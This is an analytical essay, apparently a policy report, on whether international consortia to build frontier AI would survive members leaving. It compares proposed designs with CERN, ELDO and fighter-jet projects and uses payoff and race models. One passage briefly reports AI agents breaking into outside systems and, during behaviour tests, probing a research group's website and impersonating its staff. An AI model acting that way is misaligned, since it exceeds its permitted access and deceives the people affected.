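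| Cost | 15bn Swiss francs for the first stage of the next machine | $196m in ELDO's first estimate | €100bn for FCAS | Perhaps $500bn over four years |
| Private ownership | None | Firms work under contract | Firms hold the know-how | Companies hold the know-how, the weights and most of the chips |
| Speed | Decades for a machine | Six years from agreement to Ariane's first flight | Over twenty years from launch to service | A new leading model about every seven weeks |

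Frontier AI has military value, as fighter jets do, but its military uses are harder to separate from its civilian ones. CERN's founders could rule out military work because their physics didn't need it. An AI consortium could hardly do the same, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, a commercial model and the leading one at the time, because of worries about cybersecurity at home. Users in allied countries also lost access, and apparently no one in Washington had considered them.

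Frontier AI already brings in commercial revenue. Anthropic, the American company behind Fable and the other Claude models, took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its revenue grew by about 145 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) highlights this slowdown and the company's return to an operating loss, of $567 million. ELDO's members argued over whether there would be a business at all, whereas the doubt about frontier AI is whether the business can fund its own growth.

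Estimates of the cost of a joint project differ widely. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) want mid-sized economies to build frontier AI together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, they project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. They think the computers Europe already has or plans could produce frontier models within a few years, although keeping up would take much more. Leicht estimates a cost of about $500 billion over four years. More than half of that is for some 3 million advanced chips and their data centres, and another $80 billion is for keeping the support of voters and affected industries.

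Leicht warns that his chip figures could be far off, but the leading companies' spending supports the higher estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on compute (chips and computing time) and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. A consortium could spend less, because it would not have to serve millions of customers from the start.

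Private ownership would complicate any deal between governments. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's stock market filing, reports that the founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. A government trying to bring such a company into a consortium might have as little influence as France had over Dassault. The Fable 5 shutdown suggests that Washington can stop a company from supplying foreigners, but making it teach them its methods would be much harder.

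Rapid technical change makes a treaty hard to draft. Intelsat's members took four years, from 1969 to 1973, to replace their interim agreement. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it would grow roughly fortyfold in four years, so votes and cost shares that were fair when talks began could be badly out of date by the end. By Powell's reasoning, such rapid change would also make a bargain harder to keep than Intelsat's was.

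### Who has the compute

Estimates of each country's share of compute agree on the broad picture, though they measure different things:

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Chips delivered, 2022 to late 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Forecast of ownership, 2031 | About 69% | 15% | About 16% |

Epoch AI counted the clusters and later used customs records to trace where chips had gone (*Geopolitics of AI*). The forecast, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, gives Europe about 5 per cent. The 18 per cent delivered to everyone else almost certainly includes data centres that American companies own abroad, so a coalition without the United States would control less than 18 per cent.

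No country can supply all its own AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field (2026). China's own supply is small, and Epoch AI expects the country's main chip designer, Huawei, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. The United States is therefore the only state whose companies could plausibly outbuild a consortium, though they would still rely on foreign factories.

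### Whether the winner takes all

In the payoff model, s is the market share that state A would win by leaving, and it is close to 1 if the winner takes everything and A expects to win.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that frontier AI works roughly like this because of its fixed costs. Training a model costs more than $100 million, but each extra customer costs little to serve, so the biggest supplier can undercut the others. High fixed costs raise s because few rivals can afford to enter, but they also make it more expensive for A to go alone. If development cost 120 instead of 60, A would leave at s = 0.9 only if returns were above 141, up from 71.

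Serving customers may also cost more than this argument assumes. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was almost 60 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter, although part of the bill was for research. Fixed costs alone would probably lead to a handful of suppliers, as with large airliners, rather than one.

AI that speeds up AI research could do more to make a lead last. According to Anthropic's filing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals otherwise. Leicht adds that followers may not be able to use the best tools, since Anthropic already limits how its most advanced models can be used to build rival ones.

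Whether a lead compounds depends on how fast followers can copy. Suppose a follower is six months behind. Each year the leader gains an extra three months of progress from its better tools, while the follower gains an extra two from copying and hiring. The gap grows by only a month a year. If the leader gained an extra twelve months from its tools instead, the gap would reach 16 months after one year. The share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence of which case is closer to the truth, because writing code may not be what limits the pace of research.

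The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models, shows no clear sign of compounding yet. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. But the scale is a statistical construction, and steady progress so far doesn't rule out faster progress later.

The lead on this index has also been short-lived. GPT-4 held it for about a year, but from February 2024 to June 2026 it changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch AI's finding. To see what this does to s, suppose the leader at any moment makes 90 per cent of sales and its only rival makes the rest:

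| Share of the time A expects to lead | s | A leaves if returns are above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 71 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 109 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 240 |

Frequent changes of leader therefore lower s for any one company, but they have not lowered it for the United States, because the lead has passed between American companies. The value of s for a country is the relevant one here, since a consortium's members are countries. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November 2026 the two models at the top of the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were both American.

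Revenue data support the same conclusion. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as the combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of GPT. The two American companies therefore receive about 91 per cent of the revenue of all eight, close to the s of 0.9 in the table. The lag is not the only cause, since Chinese developers also give away many of their models and have fewer chips. But the difference in revenue does suggest that a developer a few months behind can earn very little.

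Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that since January 2026, the best open models, whose weights anyone can download for free, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Open models take sales from everyone, so they mostly reduce the total returns rather than s. If they took 40 per cent of a market worth 100, A would no longer gain by leaving at s = 0.9, but the joint project would only just break even. They could also lower s, because A's former partners could build a rival from an open model instead of from scratch.

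The four-month gap may not last. Edwards and Emberson note that it was three months in October 2025, a small change that could be noise or the start of a trend. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press companies to stop releasing weights as models become more dangerous. Leicht argues that followers will find it harder to imitate the best models if they can't use them. For now, s is probably well below 0.9 for any single company and fairly close to 0.9 for the United States.

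### Leaving with a copy of the model

France could take what it learned from FCAS, but it still has to pay to develop its own fighter. A member that leaves an AI consortium with a copy of the model's weights has the finished product. None of the older cases has a close equivalent.

Suppose three partners have finished a model that will earn 240, or 80 each. A member that left and built its own for 60 would need more than 58 per cent of the market to gain. If it left with a copy and spent only 10 on chips to run it, 38 per cent would be enough. Usually only the strongest partner in a fighter project can go alone, but a copy of the model would let even members that could never have built it do so, so every member has to worry about all the others.

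#### Split custody

Partners could encrypt the weights and divide the key between them, so that no member can open the file alone. With three members, they would have to decide how many parts of the key unlock it:

- One part: any member can leave with a working copy.
- Two parts: a single leaver gets nothing and the other two can continue, but they could also shut out the third.
- Three parts: nobody can be shut out, but any member can stop the project.

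Requiring two parts seems best if the main worry is one member leaving, but it does little to reassure a small state whose larger partners might abandon it. It also protects the weights better in storage than in use, because a data centre normally has to unlock them to run the model, and the government that controls the building could then try to take them.

The people who trained the model know how to train another. Leicht describes hiring researchers from competitors as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. A government that left the consortium could bring its own staff home, as it could from a fighter project.

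#### Control of chips

A country that left would still need chips to run the model and build its successor. This would deter most countries from leaving, but not the United States, which could take most of the compute with it. A member might also seize any chips on its territory, so partners would want to spread them out or keep them in the country with the most to lose from a break-up.

Smugglers also get around controls on chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that they took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. Smuggling on this scale may not give China enough chips to overtake the leader, but a government that wants a copied model for its spies or armed forces needs far fewer chips than a company serving the public.

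#### Obsolescence

A copied model also goes out of date quickly. If the 240 in the example arrives evenly over two years, that is 10 a month. A copy that stays ahead of free models for only four months would bring the leaver at most 40 in sales, so it would do better to stay and collect its 80. Even seven months, the average Chinese lag, would bring in at most 70. The weights alone are therefore a poor commercial reason to leave, though a state that wants the model for a cyberattack may need it only once.

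This protection is weakest if AI research compounds, because the copied model would then help to build the next one, and a leaver with enough chips could keep up. Copying is therefore most dangerous under the conditions that would produce a single winner, and when done by the member able to carry on alone. For the other members, slow access to chips and fast obsolescence may be stronger deterrents to leaving than split custody.

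### Whether shared danger would hold partners together

Partners in a fighter programme worry about a common enemy, but partners in AI also have to worry about accidents, including one another's. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into outside systems. In a milder incident in October, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff during tests of AI behaviour involving a company called Trajectory Labs, but they did not reach private data. Incidents like these can cross borders in seconds, so each government has an interest in other countries' precautions.

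An interest in avoiding accidents keeps a member in a consortium only if leaving would make an accident more likely. At returns of 240 and s = 0.6, A gains 24 by leaving on equal terms. If a disaster would cost A 2,400, leaving is a net loss once it raises the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. A might well believe the risk would rise that much if its departure would start a race. If rivals outside the consortium are racing anyway, A may think its exit makes little difference, and it could even leave because it considers its partners careless.

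The companies' response to proposals for pacing the frontier, or slowing progress at the leading laboratories by agreement, shows a similar difficulty. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does. According to the same filing, it must automate its research or lose to rivals. One would expect these positions from a company that fears both the race and dropping out of it.

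Countries can also agree on how to handle AI's dangers without running a joint laboratory. In the US-China dialogue on AI, for instance, each side can warn the other about an accident without sharing any model weights. Shared danger is a good reason to exchange warnings and agree on tests, but a weaker reason to pool the work, because pooling would spread dangerous knowledge to more countries.

Middle powers may stay together more out of need than out of fear. Leicht and Abecassis and colleagues agree that no mid-sized economy can reach the frontier alone, so a country that left a joint project would usually have to buy from the Americans or the Chinese, or use free models. The countries do have talent to pool, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who have moved to American companies,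 and bringing enough of them back might cost something like the $65 billion Leicht estimates for staff.

The bond between members depends heavily on what the United States does. Leicht expects it to try to draw individual members away, perhaps by offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American protection. The Fable 5 shutdown reduced trust in American supply, much as NASA's terms for Symphonie did. A few years of dependable access could restore that trust.

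### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The usual argument for joining forces in AI is that fewer competitors would take fewer risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

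Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

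safety level = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A higher μ means more, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. Here is the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from their formulas:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
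| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts, but they show why Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust. Less intuitively, ignorance is always safest in the model, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Outside evaluators could therefore do some harm by telling competitors how capable each AI system is, though secrecy also makes trust harder to build.

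Armstrong and colleagues do not model how teams decide to merge, pay for a merger, argue over their shares or leave, but their results can still be used to see what a break-up might do. If five hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities merge into two, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 50 per cent. If the mergers then collapse and every team has learned what the others can do, the chance rises to 83 per cent, slightly more than if nobody had merged.

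The model also suggests that a coalition's effect depends on which countries join it. If they would otherwise have stayed out of the race, their coalition adds a competitor. Going from two hostile teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent when capabilities are unknown. This probably overstates the danger from a coalition that starts far behind, because the model assumes that every team has the same prospects. It also assumes a single race with one winner, which fits poorly with a lead that changes every few weeks, unless one of those changes turns out to be final.

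### Coalitions with a leader, of followers, and for safety research

A coalition that includes the United States would first have to give it a reason to join. Its companies are already paying for their own projects, so going alone costs them nothing extra. Forethought suggests that the United States might join because it relies more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. Leicht mentions European machines for making advanced chips and East Asian memory chips. Allies could use these to bargain for a place in a joint project, but they could also trade them for guaranteed access, which would be simpler for both sides.

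If such a coalition did form, it would probably need terms like Intelsat's, with the leader managing the project and holding most of the votes. The leader might also keep the weights and give its partners only the right to use the model. That would limit copying but leave the partners dependent on American goodwill, a dependence many of them would have joined to escape. The coalition might last while the United States wanted allied support but would be unlikely to survive an American exit.

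The members of a coalition of followers need one another, and none has an obvious way to finish alone. They are more likely to lose faith in the project, as Britain did with ELDO's rocket, than to leave and complete it themselves. Leicht thinks such a project might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch, if all goes well. At the recent pace, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by 28 points in that time, three and a half times the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Each delay would make members more tempted to accept an American offer.

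The followers could reduce this risk by committing most of the money and chips at the start, on terms that a leaver could not reverse. Like the Eurofighter's penalties, such terms work best against members that want to save money. If the project succeeded, a member with its own AI company and plenty of chips could leave with a valuable model, so the coalition would then also need strict control of the weights.

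A coalition limited to safety research comes closest to CERN. It could publish most of its results and would cost far less than a frontier model, and its members would have little to fear from one another's gains. But states could use the published results without paying, so the coalition would need to offer members benefits such as compute for experiments and early access to frontier models for testing. Companies own those models, so access would depend on their consent or on laws requiring it.

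A coalition for AI safety research is the most likely kind to last, but it would neither give middle powers a model of their own nor remove a competitor from the race. Its members would also have to keep deciding what counts as safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell and more useful to an army, so the members could still end up arguing about strategic technology.

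## Assessing the proposed AI consortia

Researchers have published several plans for governments to build advanced AI together. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels research group Centre for Future Generations, sets out a design for a European laboratory. Abecassis, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a partnership of mid-sized economies. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty that would put the United States in charge. His draft defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would make a joint project unnecessary by leaving the work to companies and letting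 people and governments everywhere buy shares in them.

| | European laboratory | Middle-power partnership | American-led project | Open shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Mid-sized economies, not named | United States and eight allies, then others | Anyone who buys shares |
| Money | €30–35bn over three years | No total | No total | Sale of shares |
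| Votes | Partly by investment | Not specified | By investment, 52% American | By class of share |
| Who builds the models | Its own staff and partner institutes | A few core facilities | A company under contract | Companies |
| Terms for leaving | None, but a CERN-style seven-year commitment suggested | None | None | Sell the shares |

None of the three joint projects has a withdrawal clause. This is understandable in early proposals, but it leaves open what a departing member could take with it.

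### A European laboratory

Petropoulos and colleagues borrowed more from ARPA-style research agencies than from CERN. These agencies give programme directors money and unusual freedom. Each member government would send one political representative to a board, and an executive director would run the laboratory day to day. Partner institutes across Europe would do the less sensitive research, and in-house teams would handle work with possible military uses. About €25 billion of the budget would pay for data centres.

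The first member to leave would probably be one that paid a lot and hosted little, after about three years. The opening budget covers one round of programmes, and AI chips last about four years on average, so governments would have to find a second large sum just as the first machines were wearing out. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would save their whole contribution by leaving, but an EU member would save only part of its share, because some of the money would come from the EU budget, which it would still pay into.

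How much a country lost by leaving would depend on how the laboratory released its models. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory begin by publishing its models' weights, then license more dangerous models to qualified firms in return for funding, and finally run the most dangerous ones only as a service on its own computers. A country that left during the first stage could still download the models like anyone else. In the second stage, its firms might already have copies. The laboratory could cut off a country's access only in the third stage, so members would lose least by leaving in the early years, when the laboratory most needed their money.

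Like CERN, the laboratory would need to offer benefits to keep its members, and the members would compete for those benefits. Two of CERN's largest members threatened to leave over the site of a single laboratory. *CERN for AI*, an earlier outline from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes one hub for staff and one to five for computing. More than 30 countries could join, so most would not host a hub.

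Petropoulos and colleagues expect that governments would steer programmes towards their own industries, so they keep the choice of programmes away from the board. This may not be enough, because ESRO's management also placed its own contracts and Spain and Denmark still threatened to leave over their returns. Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest that host countries could pay for their own computing hubs, but a host that did so would find it easier to keep the machines if it left.

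### What a middle-power effort would cost

The European laboratory's whole budget would cover roughly a year of computing for Anthropic at its recent rate of spending. Leicht thinks a project on that scale would be pointless, and his estimate for a serious attempt is more than ten times as large. It breaks down as follows:

| | Billions of dollars over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
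| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht's figure for chips, the largest item, is also rough. Abecassis and colleagues list what Europe had or planned in November 2025, including five "Gigafactories" due by 2027 with at least 100,000 AI chips each. At that minimum, they would have 500,000 chips in total, a sixth of the 3 million Leicht wants.

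The two plans also differ on whether a project that falls short would still be worthwhile. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a partnership that never reached the frontier would leave its members with better datasets, trained staff and stronger national AI industries. Leicht replies that a country needs its own model only if foreign suppliers might cut it off from the best ones, and in that case a second-rate model would not help much. If access is secure, he thinks importing is cheaper.

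Leicht's argument is persuasive for a government that only wants independence at the frontier, but weaker for one that also wants a reliable model for hospitals or tax offices, where a model as good as last year's best may be enough. However, the fallback benefits that Abecassis and colleagues describe would make the partnership less stable, because a member could leave and keep its trained staff and national industry.

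Leicht himself doubts that any of this will happen. He wrote the plan both for people who want to carry it out and for people who will conclude from what it requires that it is impossible.

### The middle-power partnership against the checklist

#### Whether any member could finish alone

Abecassis and colleagues think that no mid-sized economy could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy. That removes, at least at the start, the danger that broke up FCAS, which was that a member could leave and build its own. France does have Mistral, an AI company whose models they describe as comparable but not equal to the leading ones. Leicht proposes buying about half of the existing companies, with little attention to how they were organised. France might object to losing a national company in exchange for a share in a joint one, but Mistral cannot yet offer it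 a national alternative, as Dassault can.

#### Who would decide

The partnership's appointed leaders would have "operational autonomy", and member states would oversee them. Abecassis and colleagues don't specify a voting rule or a procedure for settling disputes. Leicht proposes choosing a small group of founders to run the project like a private company, with a senior politician from each country to deal with governments.

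Design authority would matter immediately, because the two plans disagree about what to build. Abecassis and colleagues want to bet partly on new methods that do not require matching American scale. Leicht thinks those methods are unlikely to work and would copy the approach that already does. Members would have to decide in the first budget how much to spend on each. A government that joined for exploratory research might resent paying for millions of chips, and one that joined to catch up quickly might resent paying for the research.

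#### What leaving would cost

Leicht would have members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, and forfeit their stake if they left early. The advance payment would probably do more than the forfeit. Suppose membership costs 100 in all, and success would make each member's stake worth 200:

| Paid so far | Still to pay | Stays if the chance of success is above | With an American offer worth 20, stays if above |
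|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 30% | 40% |
| 80 | 20 | 10% | 20% |

The threat of forfeiting its stake won't deter a government that has lost faith in the project and considers the stake worthless. Early payment gives it more reason to stay, because a government that has already paid most of its share saves little by leaving. But parliaments would then have to pay most of $500 billion before seeing a competitive model.

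#### Who would keep the know-how

Abecassis and colleagues want an agreement that protects what each partner already owns and provides for sharing what they develop together. They note that frontier AI companies rely on trade secrets more than patents. This makes these terms hard to enforce, because anyone who remembers a trade secret can still use it after their country leaves, whereas patents would continue to bind that country. They also want members to share findings regularly, but they set no limits on how a country that leaves could use those findings.

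#### Whether members could opt out of parts

Countries could take part at different levels, from founders to research partners, and contribute computers, data or staff instead of money. Leicht would similarly let outside countries pay for access without a vote. This flexibility should reduce quarrels about unwanted programmes, but it would create disputes about fair returns, because Abecassis and colleagues suggest scaling licensing rights to contributions. Suppose one country gives cash and another gives chips of equal value. If the chips last four years, they have lost half their useful life after two. The country that paid cash could reasonably ask for a larger share of the licences, and the other could answer that its chips were used for the early work.

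The founders would also have to decide who could use the models. Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether the partnership would license them, run them centrally or release them. If each government received the weights, any of them could leave and keep using the models. If one facility ran the models for everyone, a government that left would lose access, but the other members would depend on the host country. Governments that joined to avoid depending on the United States might not accept this, even if the host were France or Germany.

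#### Who would leave first

The partnership would probably be at greatest risk in its first two years, when it had spent heavily and its models were still behind. A member could then accept an American offer and take home its staff, its computers and whatever methods it had learned. All eight allies that MacAskill wants as founders of the American-led project are also on Leicht's list of members, invited countries and possible partners, so the two projects would compete for the same countries and each would give the other's members an alternative to staying.

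The Netherlands matters most because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. The partnership would depend on American chips, so Leicht proposes that it threaten to withhold those machines to deter Washington from cutting off the supply. If the Dutch government accepted an American offer, the partnership would lose a member and much of its protection against a cutoff.

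In Forethought's plan, MacAskill suggests that allies first form a coalition to bargain with the United States. A government might therefore join a middle-power partnership intending to trade its place for a seat in the American-led project. If the partnership ended before it delivered a model, that would count as a fracture, even if its members were pleased with the trade.

### The American-led project against the checklist

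In a 2025 Forethought paper, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommended Intelsat as a model but left the choice of members, voting shares and enforcement for later work. MacAskill's draft fills these in. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would provide 52 per cent of the investment and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for all countries that follow its rules and sell the remaining 23 per cent to later members and to companies. It would hire one or more AI companies to build the models, and members would need its permission to train any other model using more than a set amount of computing power.

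MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Its clauses are still worth checking because negotiators would have to settle the same points.

#### Whether 52 per cent would keep the United States in

The United States is the one member that could go alone. In the payoff model used earlier, where development costs 60, it now pays 52 per cent of the cost and takes 52 per cent of the returns. It gains by leaving if returns are above these levels:

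| American market share after leaving (s) | With a third of costs and returns | With 52% of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 150 | 360 |
| 0.7 | 109 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 71 | 76 |

If the United States expects to win nearly the whole market, the larger share makes almost no difference. Whether the allies can bring s down matters much more. MacAskill lists ways they might try, such as withholding chipmaking machines, closing their markets to American AI or forbidding their citizens to work on it. He accepts that many of these threats seem unlikely today but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. On these numbers, the allies' control over chips would do more than their votes to hold the project together.

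#### Who could outvote whom

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone as long as it kept its 52 per cent. Nine kinds of major decision need two-thirds of the votes, including the choice of company, the release of a model and changes to the treaty. Budgets are not on the list, although Intelsat's 1964 agreement required allied support for them. According to MacAskill's summary, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but he left this condition out of the draft treaty.

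The omission matters because companies could own part of the project without having a vote. If companies bought 12 of the 23 percentage points for sale, and the 10 reserved points also carried no votes, 78 voting points would remain. The United States would hold 52 of them, exactly two-thirds, and could rewrite the treaty alone.

If the rule instead means two-thirds of all the investment, the United States needs another 14.7 points, and the eight allies together have 15. If companies had bought everything else on sale, any ally with more than a third of a point could block a major decision. A small difference in wording would therefore decide whether the allies had almost no power or almost all of them had a veto.

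#### Other clauses in the draft

| What the draft provides | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Enforcing the agreement takes two-thirds of the votes | The United States could block action against itself |
| Half the computing is in the United States, half "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries" | The United States is a founding member, so all of it could be there |
| Non-members that follow the rules get part of the profits and access to released models | An ally could leave to save money and keep some of the benefits |
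| The project owns its models and research | The contractor's engineers could still use what they had learned |
| Permanent terms must follow within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner | The allies might renegotiate when they had least to offer |

The last clause copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate, but Intelsat's European members gained bargaining power while they waited, whereas the allies in MacAskill's project could lose it. They would have agreed not to train rival models, and once AGI existed, the United States might no longer need their researchers or, after a few years, even their machines. Renegotiating earlier, such as two years after signature, would protect them better.

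MacAskill foresees that the United States might take over the data centres once it had AGI. In his summary, he proposes two safeguards that the draft treaty lacks. Each of the nine founding countries would hold part of the key to the model's weights, and six parts would be needed to unlock them. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

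If any one of the nine founders could use the switches alone, it could stop the project during a quarrel over money. The United States could block their use if all nine had to agree. Requiring five or six to agree would avoid both problems, but the allies would still need switches that worked inside a building guarded by American soldiers.

#### What the members would fight over

The most bitter dispute might be among companies. The company that won the contract would have design authority and vast sums for training, while its competitors would need the project's permission to keep building frontier models. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, and the two that lost would have strong reasons to lobby Washington against the treaty. The project could hire all three, but then someone would have to choose between their designs.

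The consortium would also depart from fair return. If half the computing really were outside the United States, the eight allies would host 50 per cent of it for 15 per cent of the investment, a return coefficient of 3.3 for data centres. Countries that joined later would host none. The contract for development, the work that teaches firms the most, would probably go to an American company, so the imbalance there would favour the United States.

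Rights of use may be even harder to settle. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes to decide when to deploy a model, but has no rule on who may use it before then. A simple majority would presumably be enough to decide that, so the United States could let its own armed forces use a model before its allies had access.

The United States would be the most damaging member to lose because it could leave with at least half the computers and most of the engineers. It would be most likely to leave just after the project had built something decisive. An ally might leave earlier to save money, but the project could survive that.

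### Buying shares instead of founding a consortium

Under Bostrom's plan, one or more AI companies, probably American, would sell shares around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Different classes of share could carry different numbers of votes. The plan resembles the present arrangement, but with more foreign shareholders and stronger protection for them. It does not create a consortium, since governments would not have to run anything together.

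Leaving would be easy and fairly harmless. A government could leave by selling its shares, as BAE Systems did at Airbus, and would take no engineers or model weights with it. Fair return would also be simpler, because dividends follow ownership and nobody has promised work to national firms.

The host government might seize the company or restrict it so heavily that foreign shareholders were left with little. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more exposed to this than arms manufacturers, because they would make larger profits, create fewer jobs and perhaps be blamed for unemployment. He suggests treaties against nationalisation and data centres spread across several other countries, whose governments could seize them in retaliation as a last resort. He also hopes that wealthy and powerful shareholders would defend everyone's property rights along with their own.

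A company can be widely owned but controlled by a few shareholders. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If 1 per cent of the shares were special, their holders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but Anthropic's stock market filing leaves its founders in control.

Shares also don't guarantee access. If a foreign government had owned part of Anthropic when Washington shut down Fable 5, it would have kept its shares, but its hospitals and armed forces would have lost the model. Bostrom's plan could reduce resentment over who gets rich from AI, but it does much less to ease the fear of being cut off, which is the main reason middle powers want a consortium.

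Bostrom claims only that the proposal would be fairer than the realistic alternatives. If the United States nationalised AGI, about 96 per cent of the world's population would have no stake in it. He roughly estimates that the benefits would then be distributed even more unequally than ownership of the world's company shares is today. The estimate assumes that all Americans would benefit equally, so if anything it understates the inequality.

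### Objections to building together at all

#### That a shared project would leak

Chatham House reports a worry that giving a central institution access to companies' best models could make those models less secure. Testing a model thoroughly may require copying it, and the copy could spread before the tests are finished. MacAskill also concedes that a project involving more countries is harder to secure than a purely American one.

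In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes merging companies and countries into one civilian project, but in stages. They would first build secure chips and data centres, then pool their safety research, and only later pool their most capable models. He would also divide technical secrets among teams, so that one departing member or disloyal employee could take only some of them.

This order would make an early exit much less dangerous, because a country that left in the first stage would take little more than knowledge of how to protect computers. But members would wait years for the models that had attracted them. Brundage recognises that dividing up the secrets may make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. It could also make the parts hard to fit together, as ELDO's members found with their rocket.

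A consortium's security should be compared with that of existing AI companies, which already leak. Leicht describes researchers carrying methods from one American laboratory to the next so often that no secret lasts long. He also expects fewer leaks as companies keep their teams further apart. A consortium might therefore leak no more than the industry does now, but it could well leak more than the industry will in a few years.

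#### That inspection should come first

Another objection is that AI safety lacks enforcement more than it lacks research. On this view, a new laboratory would add one more developer a few generations behind the leaders, and merging all the existing developers is unrealistic. The proposed alternative is for governments to agree on limits that no developer may cross and set up a body to check compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chatham House allows that such an agency might be a better model than CERN, though it also thinks a research body could complement one.

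Inspection has a clear advantage in stability. Inspectors would need to know how much computing a company uses and how it tests its models, but member states would not have to share designs, divide work or agree on who leads. A country that left would take much less with it. Its departure could still do a lot of harm, because inspection is meant to cover every country able to build dangerous models.

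There is a strong case for starting with inspection if a government's aim is to prevent accidents and races, but inspection would not give middle powers a model of their own or protect them from an American cut-off. MacAskill's draft partly combines inspection with building a model, because the project would also supervise large training runs outside it, but it would then be competing with the companies it inspected.

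### How long a consortium takes to found

CERN took nearly five years to set up. Seifert, in an essay arguing that Europe could build a CERN for AI, puts the time from the first public proposal to full ratification at almost four and a half years, but the dates add up to more:

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Message from Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne | December 1949 | 0 |
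| UNESCO resolution | June 1950 | 6 |
| Agreement on a provisional council | February 1952 | 26 |
| Signature of the convention | July 1953 | 43 |
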